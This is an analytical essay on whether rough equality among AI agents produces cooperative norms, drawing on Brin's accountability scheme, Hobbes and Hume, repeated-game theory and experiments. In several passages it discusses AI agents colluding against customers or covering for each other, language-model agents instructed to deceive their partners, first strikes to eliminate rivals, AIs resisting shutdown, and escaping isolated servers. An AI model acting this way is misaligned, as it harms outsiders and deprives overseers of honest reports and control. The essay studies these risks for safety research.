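# Does rough parity among AI agents produce cooperative norms?

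## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Companies now run such agents in large teams, and agents with different owners have begun to deal with one another. Some people hope that AI agents will restrain each other. They argue that if no agent is much stronger than the rest, none can easily bully the others, so they will settle into cooperative norms, as roughly equal people supposedly did. The idea has old roots in political philosophy. It appeals to people who worry about AI safety partly because it relies little on human supervisors, who may be unable to follow what very capable systems are doing.

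The strongest form of the claim is that agents of similar strength can hurt each other, so each gains by holding back. Because they interact repeatedly, holding back becomes a norm that they expect each other to follow and punish each other for breaking. The norm also protects humans, because an agent that cheats or attacks people threatens its peers, which have the motive and the strength to stop it.

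Any of these links can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Two armed gangs may leave each other alone out of fear, without sharing any norm. They may also follow a strict code with each other that does nothing for the shopkeepers they both extort. The link from the agents' norm to human safety is the one most people care about, but it usually gets the least argument.

### Brin's rivals with names

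David Brin, a science-fiction author and a physicist by training, has argued a version of this for years. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he advised readers who fear a runaway system to "give it rivals who are just as smart". He argues that the world needs more AIs rather than fewer, so long as they are independent, relatively equal and have reasons to hold each other to account. He draws on human examples, such as the checks and balances of the American constitution and the rivalry of firms, lawyers and scientists.

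WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* later set out the proposal in detail. Brin thinks most people picture AI as a tool of a few giant institutions, a blob that copies itself everywhere, or a single overlord. None of these leaves anyone to hold accountable or anyone able to enforce accountability. So Brin wants AIs to become separate individuals "of relatively equal competitive strength", each with a registered "true name". Clever systems could forge a name that was only a code, so every AI above some level of ability would also keep a "Soul Kernel" in one particular piece of hardware. Most of the AI's computing could happen elsewhere, but a customer or rival could query the kernel, much like checking a driver's licence, to see which AI is acting.

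AIs would then earn memory, processing power or physical resources by detecting and denouncing peers that misbehave. People and friendly AIs would refuse to do business with any system that failed the identity check, and such refusals can spread faster than a parliament can pass laws. An AI that lost its kernel, for example after a lawsuit, would have to find another trusted host or live as an outlaw. Brin doesn't specify the court procedure. He admits he doesn't know whether the scheme will work, but insists that nothing else can.

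Brin's proposal includes much besides equality: a registry, paid informers, a boycott, and hosts who can evict. If the whole package worked, nobody could tell from its success how much equality had contributed. Brin has recently emphasized identity. In a comment under the blog post *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is*, Brin (2026) wrote that incentives for accountability only work on entities that have individuality. In *AIlien Minds* and its updates, Brin (2026) warns that locking AIs away on isolated servers rewards the ones that escape, so designers should make individuality advantageous. Equality has the narrower role of keeping any one agent from becoming too powerful for its rivals to check.

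In an old exchange about Brin's idea in the Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, Michael Anissimov objected that an AI might not care at all about an invitation to join a society, since the human wish to belong took millions of years of group life to evolve. The reply was that the AIs don't need to care, because the advantages of civilisation are so great that joining would be their only rational choice. That reply makes the argument depend entirely on the payoffs, which can be examined.

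Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, offer a different defence of a world with many AIs, based on institutions. They expect intelligence to grow like a city, out of billions of humans and far more agents, and write that "Power must check power". A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and a court's AI might check the risk assessments that the executive's AI produces. They compare this to a courtroom, which functions because judge, attorney and jury are defined roles, whoever fills them. This is close to the reverse of Brin's view, since for Evans and colleagues an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill its role. Their argument also depends much less on parity. An auditor needs access, authority and enough skill to understand the books, but human auditors do their job with far less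 wealth and power than the firms they inspect.

### Hume and Hobbes on equality

The parity claim has a mixed philosophical pedigree. In *Of Justice*, from the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could hold no property against our will, because society "supposes a degree of equality". Hume thought this was plainly our situation with animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see the peoples they colonised the same way, and had thrown off justice and even humanity towards them.

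This makes rough equality a condition of justice but not a guarantee of it. Hume also requires that goods be neither superabundant nor desperately scarce, and that people be neither wholly generous nor wholly rapacious. In a famine, the rules of property lapse. A decent man who falls among ruffians has to arm himself, even though the ruffians are presumably about as strong as one another. The equality Hume has in mind is in the power to make others feel your resentment, not in wealth. He thought that keeping possessions equal would require a tyrannical inquisition.

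The argument is less comforting about strong AIs than its users tend to assume. The AIs may well be roughly equal to each other, but humans may be the weak creatures in Hume's example, who can claim gentle treatment and nothing more. Hume does describe two ways a weaker group might still come to be owed justice. First, he observed that men, when united, have the force to keep women down, yet women are commonly able to break up that alliance. Second, he thought that justice extends to more people as separate societies find it useful to deal with each other.

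Thomas Hobbes had argued a century earlier that equality leads to war. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he holds that people are near enough equal that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Because their abilities are equal, they have equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Each knows that the other may strike, and the reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", meaning to master the others first. Without a common power over them all, the result is a war of every man against every man.

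*The Polarity Problem* (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, draft, 2023) models anticipation by asking when the first very capable AI would eliminate the second. The first succeeds if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second needs to catch up and then prepare a defence. If the two start level, the attacker still wins whenever attacks are quicker to prepare than defences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein read the work on computer security as suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, though heavy investment may favour the defender. So the first step of the parity argument, that agents who can hurt each other will hold back, depends on how quickly attacks can be prepared compared with defences, which is independent of parity.

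Hume and Hobbes can both be right, because equality may be necessary for justice and also give rivals a reason to strike first where nobody enforces rules. Brin would have to answer Hobbes that the rivals themselves make up the common power that enforces rules, which may be possible but has to be shown.

### Equal in what, and with whom

Parity means that agents are roughly equal in what they can do to and for each other. Agents can be equal in one respect and very unequal in another.

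- Capability: how well the agents plan, persuade, write code, attack and defend.
- Resources: the money, computing power and equipment each one controls. Two copies of the same model have the same capability, and one may still have a thousand times the hardware.
- Information: what each agent knows about the situation and about the other agents, including whether it can see what they did last time.
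- Patience: how much an agent values the next round relative to this one. Game theorists write it as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, ten points in the next round are worth nine points now.
- Legal rights: whether an agent can own things, make binding contracts and sue.

Parity among AIs is different from parity between AIs and humans, which may be dangerous. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) sorts AI systems by power. Humans can switch off the weak ones, and the very strongest could overpower humanity without much risk. The strategic conflict arises in the wide middle band of roughly human-level systems. The law treats an AI as its maker's property, and a company gains by shutting down or reprogramming a system whose goals differ from its own. A system that foresees this gains by resisting. In this model, because the two sides are nearly equal in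 capability, each does best by disabling the other first.

Salib and Goldstein would leave capability unchanged but give AIs the legal rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (suits for harm done to them). A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But small trades, such as computing power for a medical cure, could add up until both sides gained more from continuing to trade than from victory. A right not to be shut down would help much less on its own, because humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it. The model treats all AIs as a single player, so it leaves open whether parity among AIs helps.

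Brin hopes that in a world of many strong AIs, humans could tip the balance between rivals and so be worth having as allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly compare humans to small states in coalitions. They also argue that if each new AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values, a single winner would have only that chance of sharing them, while about ten per cent of a large population would share them and advocate for us. This assumes that the chances are independent, which is doubtful if a handful of companies train all the systems in similar ways. They tentatively prefer many AIs to one, but also warn that humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty" of AI conflict.

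### The prisoner's dilemma, norms and collusion

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation a norm has to overcome. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In the table, the first number in each cell is the row player's score and the second is the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
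| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Each player gains more by defecting either way, so two players who reason correctly each end up with 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. A social dilemma is any situation like this, in which each agent gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

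In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the two players have the same options, information and payoffs, and they still defect. An AI that works through that round also defects, although Brin wrote that the benefits of fair competition would be clear to any AI that works through the dilemma. Cooperation can last if the same players expect to meet again and care enough about later rounds, but this depends on patience and the chance to punish as well as parity.

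Cooperation is acting for joint benefit when an agent could gain in the short run by not doing so. A cooperative norm is a shared pattern of cooperation that agents expect of each other and enforce. One round of 3 and 3 is cooperation, but showing a norm takes a history that includes some response to breaches. Collusion is cooperation among some agents that harms people outside the group or breaks the rules those people set. If the players are two sellers and cooperating means keeping the price high, the payoffs in the table stay the same, but the sellers get their 3 and 3 at their customers' expense. The sellers' scores alone can't distinguish this collusion from harmless cooperation.

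The story behind the prisoner's dilemma illustrates a particular problem for Brin's plan. Two partners in crime sit in separate cells, and each can get a lighter sentence by testifying against the other. Between the partners, silence is cooperation and testimony is defection. Brin needs the AIs to testify, but if parity teaches them to cooperate, they may also learn to cover for each other. Large enough rewards for informers could outweigh that, and researchers have begun to test whether agents do report each other. Still, the plan relies on both cooperation and informing, which conflict, and equality among the agents doesn't determine which will prevail.

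### What a fair test looks like

Evidence for the claim has to compare equal agents with unequal ones while holding everything else constant. It also has to measure what happens to outsiders, meaning anyone affected by the agents' dealings but not part of their arrangement.

An experimenter needs to pair strong models with strong, weak with weak, and strong with weak. Without the weak-with-weak pairs, the experimenter can't separate the effect of inequality from that of lower average ability. Two copies of one model are equally able, but they may cooperate because they act alike, so testing equally able agents from different developers would help to separate likeness from parity. The number of rounds, the means of communication, the payoffs and the penalties all have to match across the groups, and the experimenter should assign partners at random so that agents already inclined to cooperate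 do not choose each other. Ideally only one kind of parity varies at a time. The results should include how often agents cooperate, whether they punish those that don't, and what the customers or overseers gained or lost.

In a short statement, Brin (2026) called reciprocal competition "the only method that ever tamed human predators". But opposing lawyers argue in front of a judge, and firms compete under laws that the state enforces. Hobbes would credit the judge and the state. Such examples cannot show whether equality or enforcement restrained the competitors, because nearly all of them involve both.

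Peace among equals is weak evidence by itself that parity produces cooperative norms. Unequal parties may be just as peaceful, so the two need to be compared. Cooperation may also produce parity, as when partners who trade for decades grow to a similar size, or when an agreement to limit weapons keeps the parties level. Equals who destroyed each other or were absorbed by a third party are no longer around to count, so those we can observe are disproportionately the ones who got along. The peace may also be only a pause. Hobbes counted as war any period in which the will to fight is plain, and he described kings as facing each other in the "posture of gladiators" even when no battle was under way. Finally, equals may keep the peace among themselves while harming others, as European powers did when they divided up other continents.

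## Repeated dealings between equals and unequals

An agent that would gain by defecting today may still cooperate if it would lose more later. To work out when this happens, game theorists often start with permanent retaliation, also called the grim trigger, in which each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Real partners are usually more forgiving, but permanent defection is the worst threat a partner can make in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent can always protect itself by defecting too. If that threat can't keep two agents cooperating, no milder one will.

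### How much patience cooperation takes

Let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, and S from cooperating with a defector. In the standard example these are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

An agent that keeps cooperating with a cooperative partner gets R in every round. With discounting, the total is R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1−δ). An agent that defects gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

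R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The change at the threshold is abrupt. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium while δ is below one half, and many others appear at exactly one half. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.)

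The discount factor can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. If the dealings have a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, an agent that values future payoffs as much as present ones still acts as if δ were 0.9. So an AI agent whose owner may replace it at any moment has less reason to fear retaliation than an equally patient agent that is sure to remain.

Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten does not change its threshold for cooperation, so an agent that is richer only in this sense is no harder to keep cooperating. Inequality matters when it changes how much an agent gains by defecting relative to how much it loses if cooperation breaks down.

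### A strong agent and a weak one

Suppose a strong agent can take more from its partner by defecting and cope better if cooperation ends. The weak agent has the standard payoffs, except that it loses much more when exploited.

| | T | R | P | S | Patience needed | Patience needed with a transfer of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Weak agent | 5 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

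The strong agent needs δ of at least (8−3)/(8−2), or about 0.83, while the weak one still needs only 0.5. Maor (2010) notes in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* that permanent retaliation is an equilibrium only if each player meets its own threshold. Extra patience on one side therefore can't make up for a lack of it on the other. At δ = 0.75, two standard agents could cooperate, but here the strong agent would defect.

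Suppose the weak agent pays the strong one x in each round in which both cooperate. The strong agent now gets 3 + x from cooperating, and its threshold falls to (5−x)/6. The weak agent gets 3 − x, and its threshold rises to (2+x)/4. Cooperation is easiest to sustain when the two thresholds are equal, which happens at x = 0.8, where both are 0.70. The weak agent could also cooperate and then keep the payment, but that gains it only 0.8, much less than outright defection, so the threat that deters defection also deters withholding the payment.

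In this example, inequality makes cooperation harder but not impossible. Unequal agents need a δ of 0.70 to cooperate, while standard equal agents need 0.5. At 0.70, the weak agent gets 2.2 points a round and the strong agent gets 3.8.

But equality doesn't explain why the standard threshold is low. Two identical agents with T = 8, R = 3, P = 2 and S = −3 each need a δ of at least 0.83 to cooperate. A transfer between them can't help, because any payment that lowers one agent's threshold raises the other's. The unequal pair with its side payment can cooperate at a lower δ than these equals.

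Unequal patience raises similar problems. Fong and Surti (2009), in *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out the best arrangements for every combination of discount factors when players can pay each other. If one player is much more patient than the other, they can sustain at best partial cooperation, with the impatient player repeatedly paying the patient one.

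### Patience permits almost anything

The folk theorem covers far more than mutual cooperation. An agent's floor is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it defends itself as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, the floor is P, the payoff from mutual defection. According to the theorem, if the agents are patient enough, any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each agent more than its floor can be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that this remains true with discounting, even when agents must find it worthwhile to carry out their threats.

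Patience makes cooperation possible, but it allows other outcomes as well. Defecting forever is always an equilibrium, since nobody gains by cooperating alone. Many other equilibria are unfair, even between identical agents. Suppose two agents with the standard payoffs both cooperate in odd rounds, but only B cooperates in even rounds. A averages 4 points per round and B averages 1.5. If B ever defects, A defects forever after, and B gets 1 point per round. Once δ reaches about 0.84, B does better by accepting the unequal arrangement than by defecting. The same can happen in larger groups. *Asymmetric Equilibria in Symmetric Multiplayer Prisoners' Dilemma Supergames* (2022) shows that identical players always have a symmetric equilibrium but may also have asymmetric ones.

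So parity doesn't select the cooperative outcome, but it may make cooperation easier to start. Suppose δ is 0.9 and an agent thinks its partner will either play permanent retaliation or always defect. Between equals with the standard payoffs, the agent should open by cooperating if it gives permanent retaliation at least a 6 per cent chance. The weak agent in the table needs 20 per cent, because it loses more when its trust is misplaced, and the strong one needs 33 per cent, because it gains less from cooperation. These thresholds again depend on the payoffs, and other unequal pairs would have lower ones.

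With three or more players, someone also has to do the punishing, and may end up worse off for it. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for larger groups rewards those who carry out a punishment. This requires that players' payoffs can vary separately, so that the group can reward one player without rewarding everyone. If all the agents want exactly the same thing, as copies of one system might, the group can't reward only those who punish. Brin's scheme similarly rewards AIs for denouncing their peers.

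### The outsider drops out of the equation

If a customer loses 10 points in every round in which the two agents cooperate, cooperation leaves the three of them 6 points worse off in total than mutual defection, because the standard pair together gains only 4 points. The threshold stays at 0.5 because the agents' T, R and P are the same however much the customer loses or gains.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* for two sellers who keep prices high. R is a seller's profit at the high price, P is its profit at the competitive price, and T is its profit from undercutting a rival that keeps the price up. A higher target price takes more patience because undercutting becomes more tempting. Pricing experiments have since tested the formula on language-model agents. The formula omits customers' losses, so it doesn't distinguish a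 good norm from a cartel, and neither do the agents' scores.

Outsiders affect whether the agents cooperate only if they can change those payoffs, as a customer can by suing or a regulator by fining. At δ = 0.9, the standard pair stops cooperating once each expects to lose more than 1.6 points a round in fines for cooperating. Someone who can be harmed but can't penalize the agents has no effect on their choice, which is close to Hume's point about creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment.

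A formal say in the arrangement may not be enough either. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) considers players who divide a dollar in every period. A coalition is "winning" if it is large enough to impose a division. If everyone can see all the payments, patient players can sustain fairly equal shares. But the paper proves that a winning coalition whose members can pay each other secretly takes the whole dollar every period, however patient the players are.

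### What weakens retaliation between equals

Retaliation only deters an agent that expects its partner to notice. Suppose the partner detects a defection with probability ρ and never raises a false alarm. As Keppo and colleagues show, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (T−R)/((T−R) + ρ(R−P)).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 0.5 when the partner catches every defection and 0.67 when it catches half of them. If it catches only one in five, the threshold is 0.83, as high as the strong agent's in the unequal pair. Poor monitoring may therefore leave equals no better placed to cooperate than unequals who can see each other's actions.

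Accidental defections cause a different problem. If each of two agents acts against its own intention 10 per cent of the time, at least one of them errs in 19 per cent of rounds, and permanent retaliation ends cooperation after about five rounds on average. The agents need to forgive, but not so readily that a cheat can pass off every defection as an accident.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies repeated dealings between language-model agents over 30 rounds. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma-3-12B, so they were equal in capability. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to probe its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, one returning to cooperation just as the other defected, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperating. When agents could send messages, those with no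 special instructions returned to cooperation after mutual defection 22 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent without messages. But agents instructed to deceive broke 84 per cent of their cooperative promises. The experiment had no pairs of unequal capability, so it can't show whether parity helped, only that parity didn't prevent cooperation from breaking down in that game.

In theory, cooperation is harder to sustain when agents know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both agents defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can survive if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "crazy" and will retaliate even when doing so hurts itself. But they also show that different kinds of craziness can support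 any of the folk theorem's outcomes, so this doesn't single out cooperation either.

Cooperation between people doesn't unravel so completely. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) gave language models a task from an earlier experiment with people, which compared games of fixed length with games that might end after any round. People cooperated in 21 per cent of choices when they knew there would be exactly four rounds, and in 38 per cent when the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, which also makes four rounds on average. With the payoffs the paper lists, the threshold is 0.54, so a δ of 0.75 is well above it, yet most choices were still defections. The models also cooperated more when the game had no fixed length, but they responded less to changes in the game than people did.

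Models also differ in how they respond to the chance that a game will end. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini switched to unconditional defection when each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last. OpenAI's model became more forgiving when that chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent, although in theory it should have become less forgiving.

The most serious problem arises when a first strike can destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. Suppose a defection has a probability q of eliminating the other agent, after which the survivor collects the 6 points a round that the two used to share. If the strike fails, both defect forever and get 1 point each a round. A very patient agent compares 3 points a round from cooperating with an expected 6q + (1−q) from striking, so it strikes whenever q is above 0.4. More patience doesn't prevent this, because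 a successful striker gets the extra points in every future round.

Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, models this more fully by letting firms go bankrupt for good and letting their financial strength rise and fall at random. A firm can always start a price war, and the stronger firm is more likely to win, so it won't settle for half the profits. If it waits, though, its rival may soon be the stronger one and demand more than half. The weaker firm would promise a large share of future profits to avoid a war, but it would break that promise once it became strong. Wiseman proves that when firms are very patient and no new firms can enter the market, every equilibrium leads quickly to a war that lasts until at most one firm remains.

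This counts against the parity argument, since the firms may start out exactly equal and expect to be equal on average, but have no way to stay equal. At moderate levels of patience, however, Wiseman finds equilibria in which firms collude while their strengths match and fight only when one pulls ahead. In these cases, parity helps keep the peace for as long as it lasts. Models of races between AI developers add other reasons to move first.

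The motive to strike can disappear if the victim can't be eliminated. Wiseman gives the example of an American railway cartel of the 1880s, whose bankrupt members kept running trains because the courts relieved them of most of their fixed costs. An AI that others can restore from a backup might be similarly hard to get rid of. The motive can also disappear if the rivals are worth more together than either would be alone. When two sellers serve different customers, the survivor of a price war may earn no more than it did before, so a war that it might lose isn't worth starting. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015) likewise recover a version of the folk theorem for two firms by restricting it to output levels at which neither can ruin the other without ruining itself.

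### Agents that can read each other's code

Software agents may be able to inspect each other's decision procedures before acting, which people can't do. Even a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can then end in cooperation. The simplest program that achieves this cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If two agents both submit it, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching, because the other's program would then defect. But renaming one variable in either program is enough to end the cooperation.

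*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical and that never cooperate with a defector. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a version of one such program. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two of these programs will cooperate with each other if their searches are long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement, because a proof of it would cause both to cooperate, so each program can find the proof.

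This kind of cooperation doesn't require parity in payoffs, resources or patience. If the strong and weak agents from the table play a single round using programs that read each other's code, the strong agent can't get its 8 points by defecting, because the weak agent's program would defect too. The strong agent gets 3 points if it cooperates and 2 if it defects, so it cooperates without any payment from the weak agent.

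The agents do need to be readable to each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, then in equilibrium that player does whatever is best for itself given the opponent's action. In the prisoner's dilemma it defects, and the other player then has no reason to cooperate, so one opaque agent is enough to prevent cooperation. Testing an agent from outside helps only if the agent can't tell a test from a real interaction. A gap in capability can matter again here, because a weak agent may be unable to follow a strong one's code, and a program defects if it can't find its proof.

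Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when everything is visible. To see which outcome prevails, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. With full transparency, every population ended up cooperating. They then limited how much of the truth about each other the programs could see, on a transparency scale from 0 to 1. At one level of caution, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population cooperated fully at 0.48. These are toy programs, and nobody can yet read a large neural network in this way.

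Duclaux and colleagues count this cooperation as collusion because the AI agents they have in mind are supposed to report on one another. Openness among AIs could support a norm that protects people, but it could also discourage AIs from informing on one another, which Brin's plan requires. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers should control how much such agents can learn about one another.

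Binding promises can also replace retaliation. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) let people in unequal prisoner's dilemmas commit beforehand to paying their partner for cooperating, and cooperation became much more common. A contract with penalties could do the same for the agents in the table. In a single round, the penalty for defecting would have to be at least 5 points for the strong agent and at least 2 for the weak one. The agents needn't be equal, but someone has to be able to take those 5 points from the strong agent, either by being more powerful than it or by holding the points as a deposit before the round begins.

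## Evolutionary models and human experiments with unequal players

Patient agents can settle into cooperation, defection or exploitation, and the folk theorem doesn't predict which. Evolutionary game theorists try to predict the outcome by modeling how strategies spread through a population. Each player follows a strategy and, without needing to reason about the future, copies strategies that earn more. Occasional mutations introduce new strategies.

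### How copying can favour cooperation

Let xᵢ be the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ the average payoff of that strategy, and f̄ the average payoff of everyone. The replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy spreads while it earns more than the average. If nobody uses it, it can't spread at all, which is why mutation matters.

Suppose a population contains only defectors and reciprocators. Reciprocators cooperate in the first round and then repeat whatever their partner last did. Pairs meet for ten rounds on average, with the standard payoffs. Two reciprocators earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 14 in total, and the reciprocator gets 9. Reciprocators therefore average 9 + 21x points and defectors average 10 + 4x, where x is the share of reciprocators.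 Reciprocators spread if they make up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6 per cent. This matches the 6 per cent chance that justified cooperating with an unknown partner at δ = 0.9.

If each strategy's share grows from one generation to the next in proportion to its payoff, reciprocators that start at 10 per cent reach 15 per cent after five generations, 31 after ten, 82 after fifteen and 99 after twenty. Those that start at 5 per cent die out. The players are equal in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the starting mix.

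Cooperation can also break down after it has spread. Among reciprocators, a player who cooperates unconditionally earns the same 30 points as everyone else, so such players can become common by chance. A defector earns 50 points against each of them. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than 44 per cent of the population, a newly arrived defector earns more than the other players, and defection spreads again.

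### When unequal players cooperate

The simple replicator model treats players as interchangeable, so it can't test whether equality matters. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, built a model that can. In each round, player i receives an endowment eᵢ and contributes a fraction xᵢ of it to a common pot. The game multiplies that contribution by the player's productivity rᵢ, and all n players split the pot equally. The payoff is

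uᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼxⱼeⱼ + (1 − xᵢ)eᵢ.

With two players and a productivity of 1.6, each contributed token pays 0.8 to each player. The contributor loses 0.2 but the pair gains 0.6, so the game is a social dilemma.

Hauser and colleagues prove that full contribution can be an equilibrium only if permanent retaliation can sustain it, which requires for every player with an endowment that

δ · (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼeⱼ ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ.

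The sum on the left is what the other players' contributions are worth to player i. The right side is what player i gains by keeping its whole endowment for one round. Here δ is the chance of another round.

Extreme inequality always violates this condition. If both players have a productivity of 1.6 and one holds more than 80 per cent of the endowment, no value of δ is high enough, because the rich player gains more by withholding its contribution than it loses when the poor player retaliates. The theory comes closest to supporting the parity argument when players differ only in endowment and payoffs are linear, as here. In that case, if any split allows full cooperation, an equal split does too.

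The result changes when productivities differ. The less productive player gets little back from its own contributions, so it has more to gain by withholding them. Giving it a smaller endowment reduces that temptation and leaves the other player with more to retaliate with. For productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the condition is easiest to meet when the more productive player has about 69 per cent of the endowment. The required δ is then 0.17, compared with 0.25 for two equal players with a productivity of 1.6.

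Hauser and colleagues tested the model on 436 people recruited online and randomly assigned them in pairs to the five arrangements in the table; 203 pairs finished. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, knew both players' endowments and productivities, and saw each other's contributions after every round. The δ and surplus columns follow from the formulas above.

| Arrangement | Endowments | Productivities | δ needed | Surplus if both give everything | Rounds in which both did |
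|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 60% | 57% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 60% | 29% |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 60% | 51% |
| Aligned: the productive player is richer | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 75% | 58% |
| Misaligned: the productive player is poorer | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | none is enough | 45% | 16% |

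Making only the endowments unequal roughly halved the share of fully cooperative rounds. Because the pairs were randomly assigned and otherwise alike, this is good evidence that equal resources can cause cooperation. But the aligned pairs, who were unequal in two respects, cooperated as much as the equal ones. They also produced the largest surplus, partly because the player who could make better use of the tokens had more of them, which gave the pair more to gain.

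The payoffs explain much of this. When both players in the second arrangement give everything, each ends up with 80 tokens. That is 55 more than the poor player would have if nobody contributed, but only 5 more than the rich player would have. In the misaligned pair, each would end up with 72.5 tokens, so the rich player is better off if nobody contributes.

Simulations gave the same ranking of the five arrangements. Because a rich player can't learn much by copying a poor one, each simulated player compares its payoff with what a randomly chosen alternative strategy would have earned, and tends to switch if the alternative is better. Players also make occasional mistakes, so permanent retaliation can't sustain cooperation. "Win-stay, lose-shift" did sustain it. This strategy contributes everything if both players gave the same fraction last time and nothing otherwise, so a single lapse is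 followed by one round without cooperation. That penalty is too mild to deter the rich player in the second arrangement, who gains 15 tokens by withholding once and loses 5 in the next round.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) repeated the five arrangements with students in Beijing, as part of a study of more than 1,600 people reported in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*. Aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus, in groups of two and of four. They then changed the game so that everyone received a fixed reward if the group's contributions reached a threshold, and nothing from the pot otherwise. In this version, pairs with unequal endowments reached the threshold less often, whether or not the richer player was more productive.

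Reciprocity mattered little in the threshold game, because a player who expects the other to give half the required amount already wants to give the rest. The difficulty is agreeing on who gives what. Equal players can split the amount evenly, but unequal players may disagree about whether fairness means equal amounts or equal fractions, and many pairs missed the threshold or overshot it in the early rounds. Equality helped by making a fair division easy to see, a benefit that doesn't depend on players being able to hurt each other. AI agents might get the same benefit from a published rule about who contributes what.

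Other experiments with people are less consistent. *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* reviews several in which unequal endowments reduced contributions, and one in which only strong inequality did. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, survey studies of asymmetric prisoner's dilemmas and report less cooperation overall. The disadvantaged players defected more in some of these studies, while those with the higher rewards did in another.

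All of these experiments fixed who played with whom. When people can choose, they consider a partner's endowment and productivity as well as past cooperation, according to *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*. Wang and colleagues note that productive people prefer to partner with each other. In a market where agents choose their partners, cooperating pairs may therefore be evenly matched even if parity did not cause their cooperation.

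### Unequal power to punish or replace

The parity argument is mostly about power, and a rich player may not be able to do much to anyone else. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) varied power directly. Players in a public goods game could pay to reduce each other's earnings, and in some groups, certain players could do more damage for the same payment. These unequal groups cooperated about as much as equal groups with the same average effectiveness, which counts against the parity argument. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak, but they punished more and earned more.

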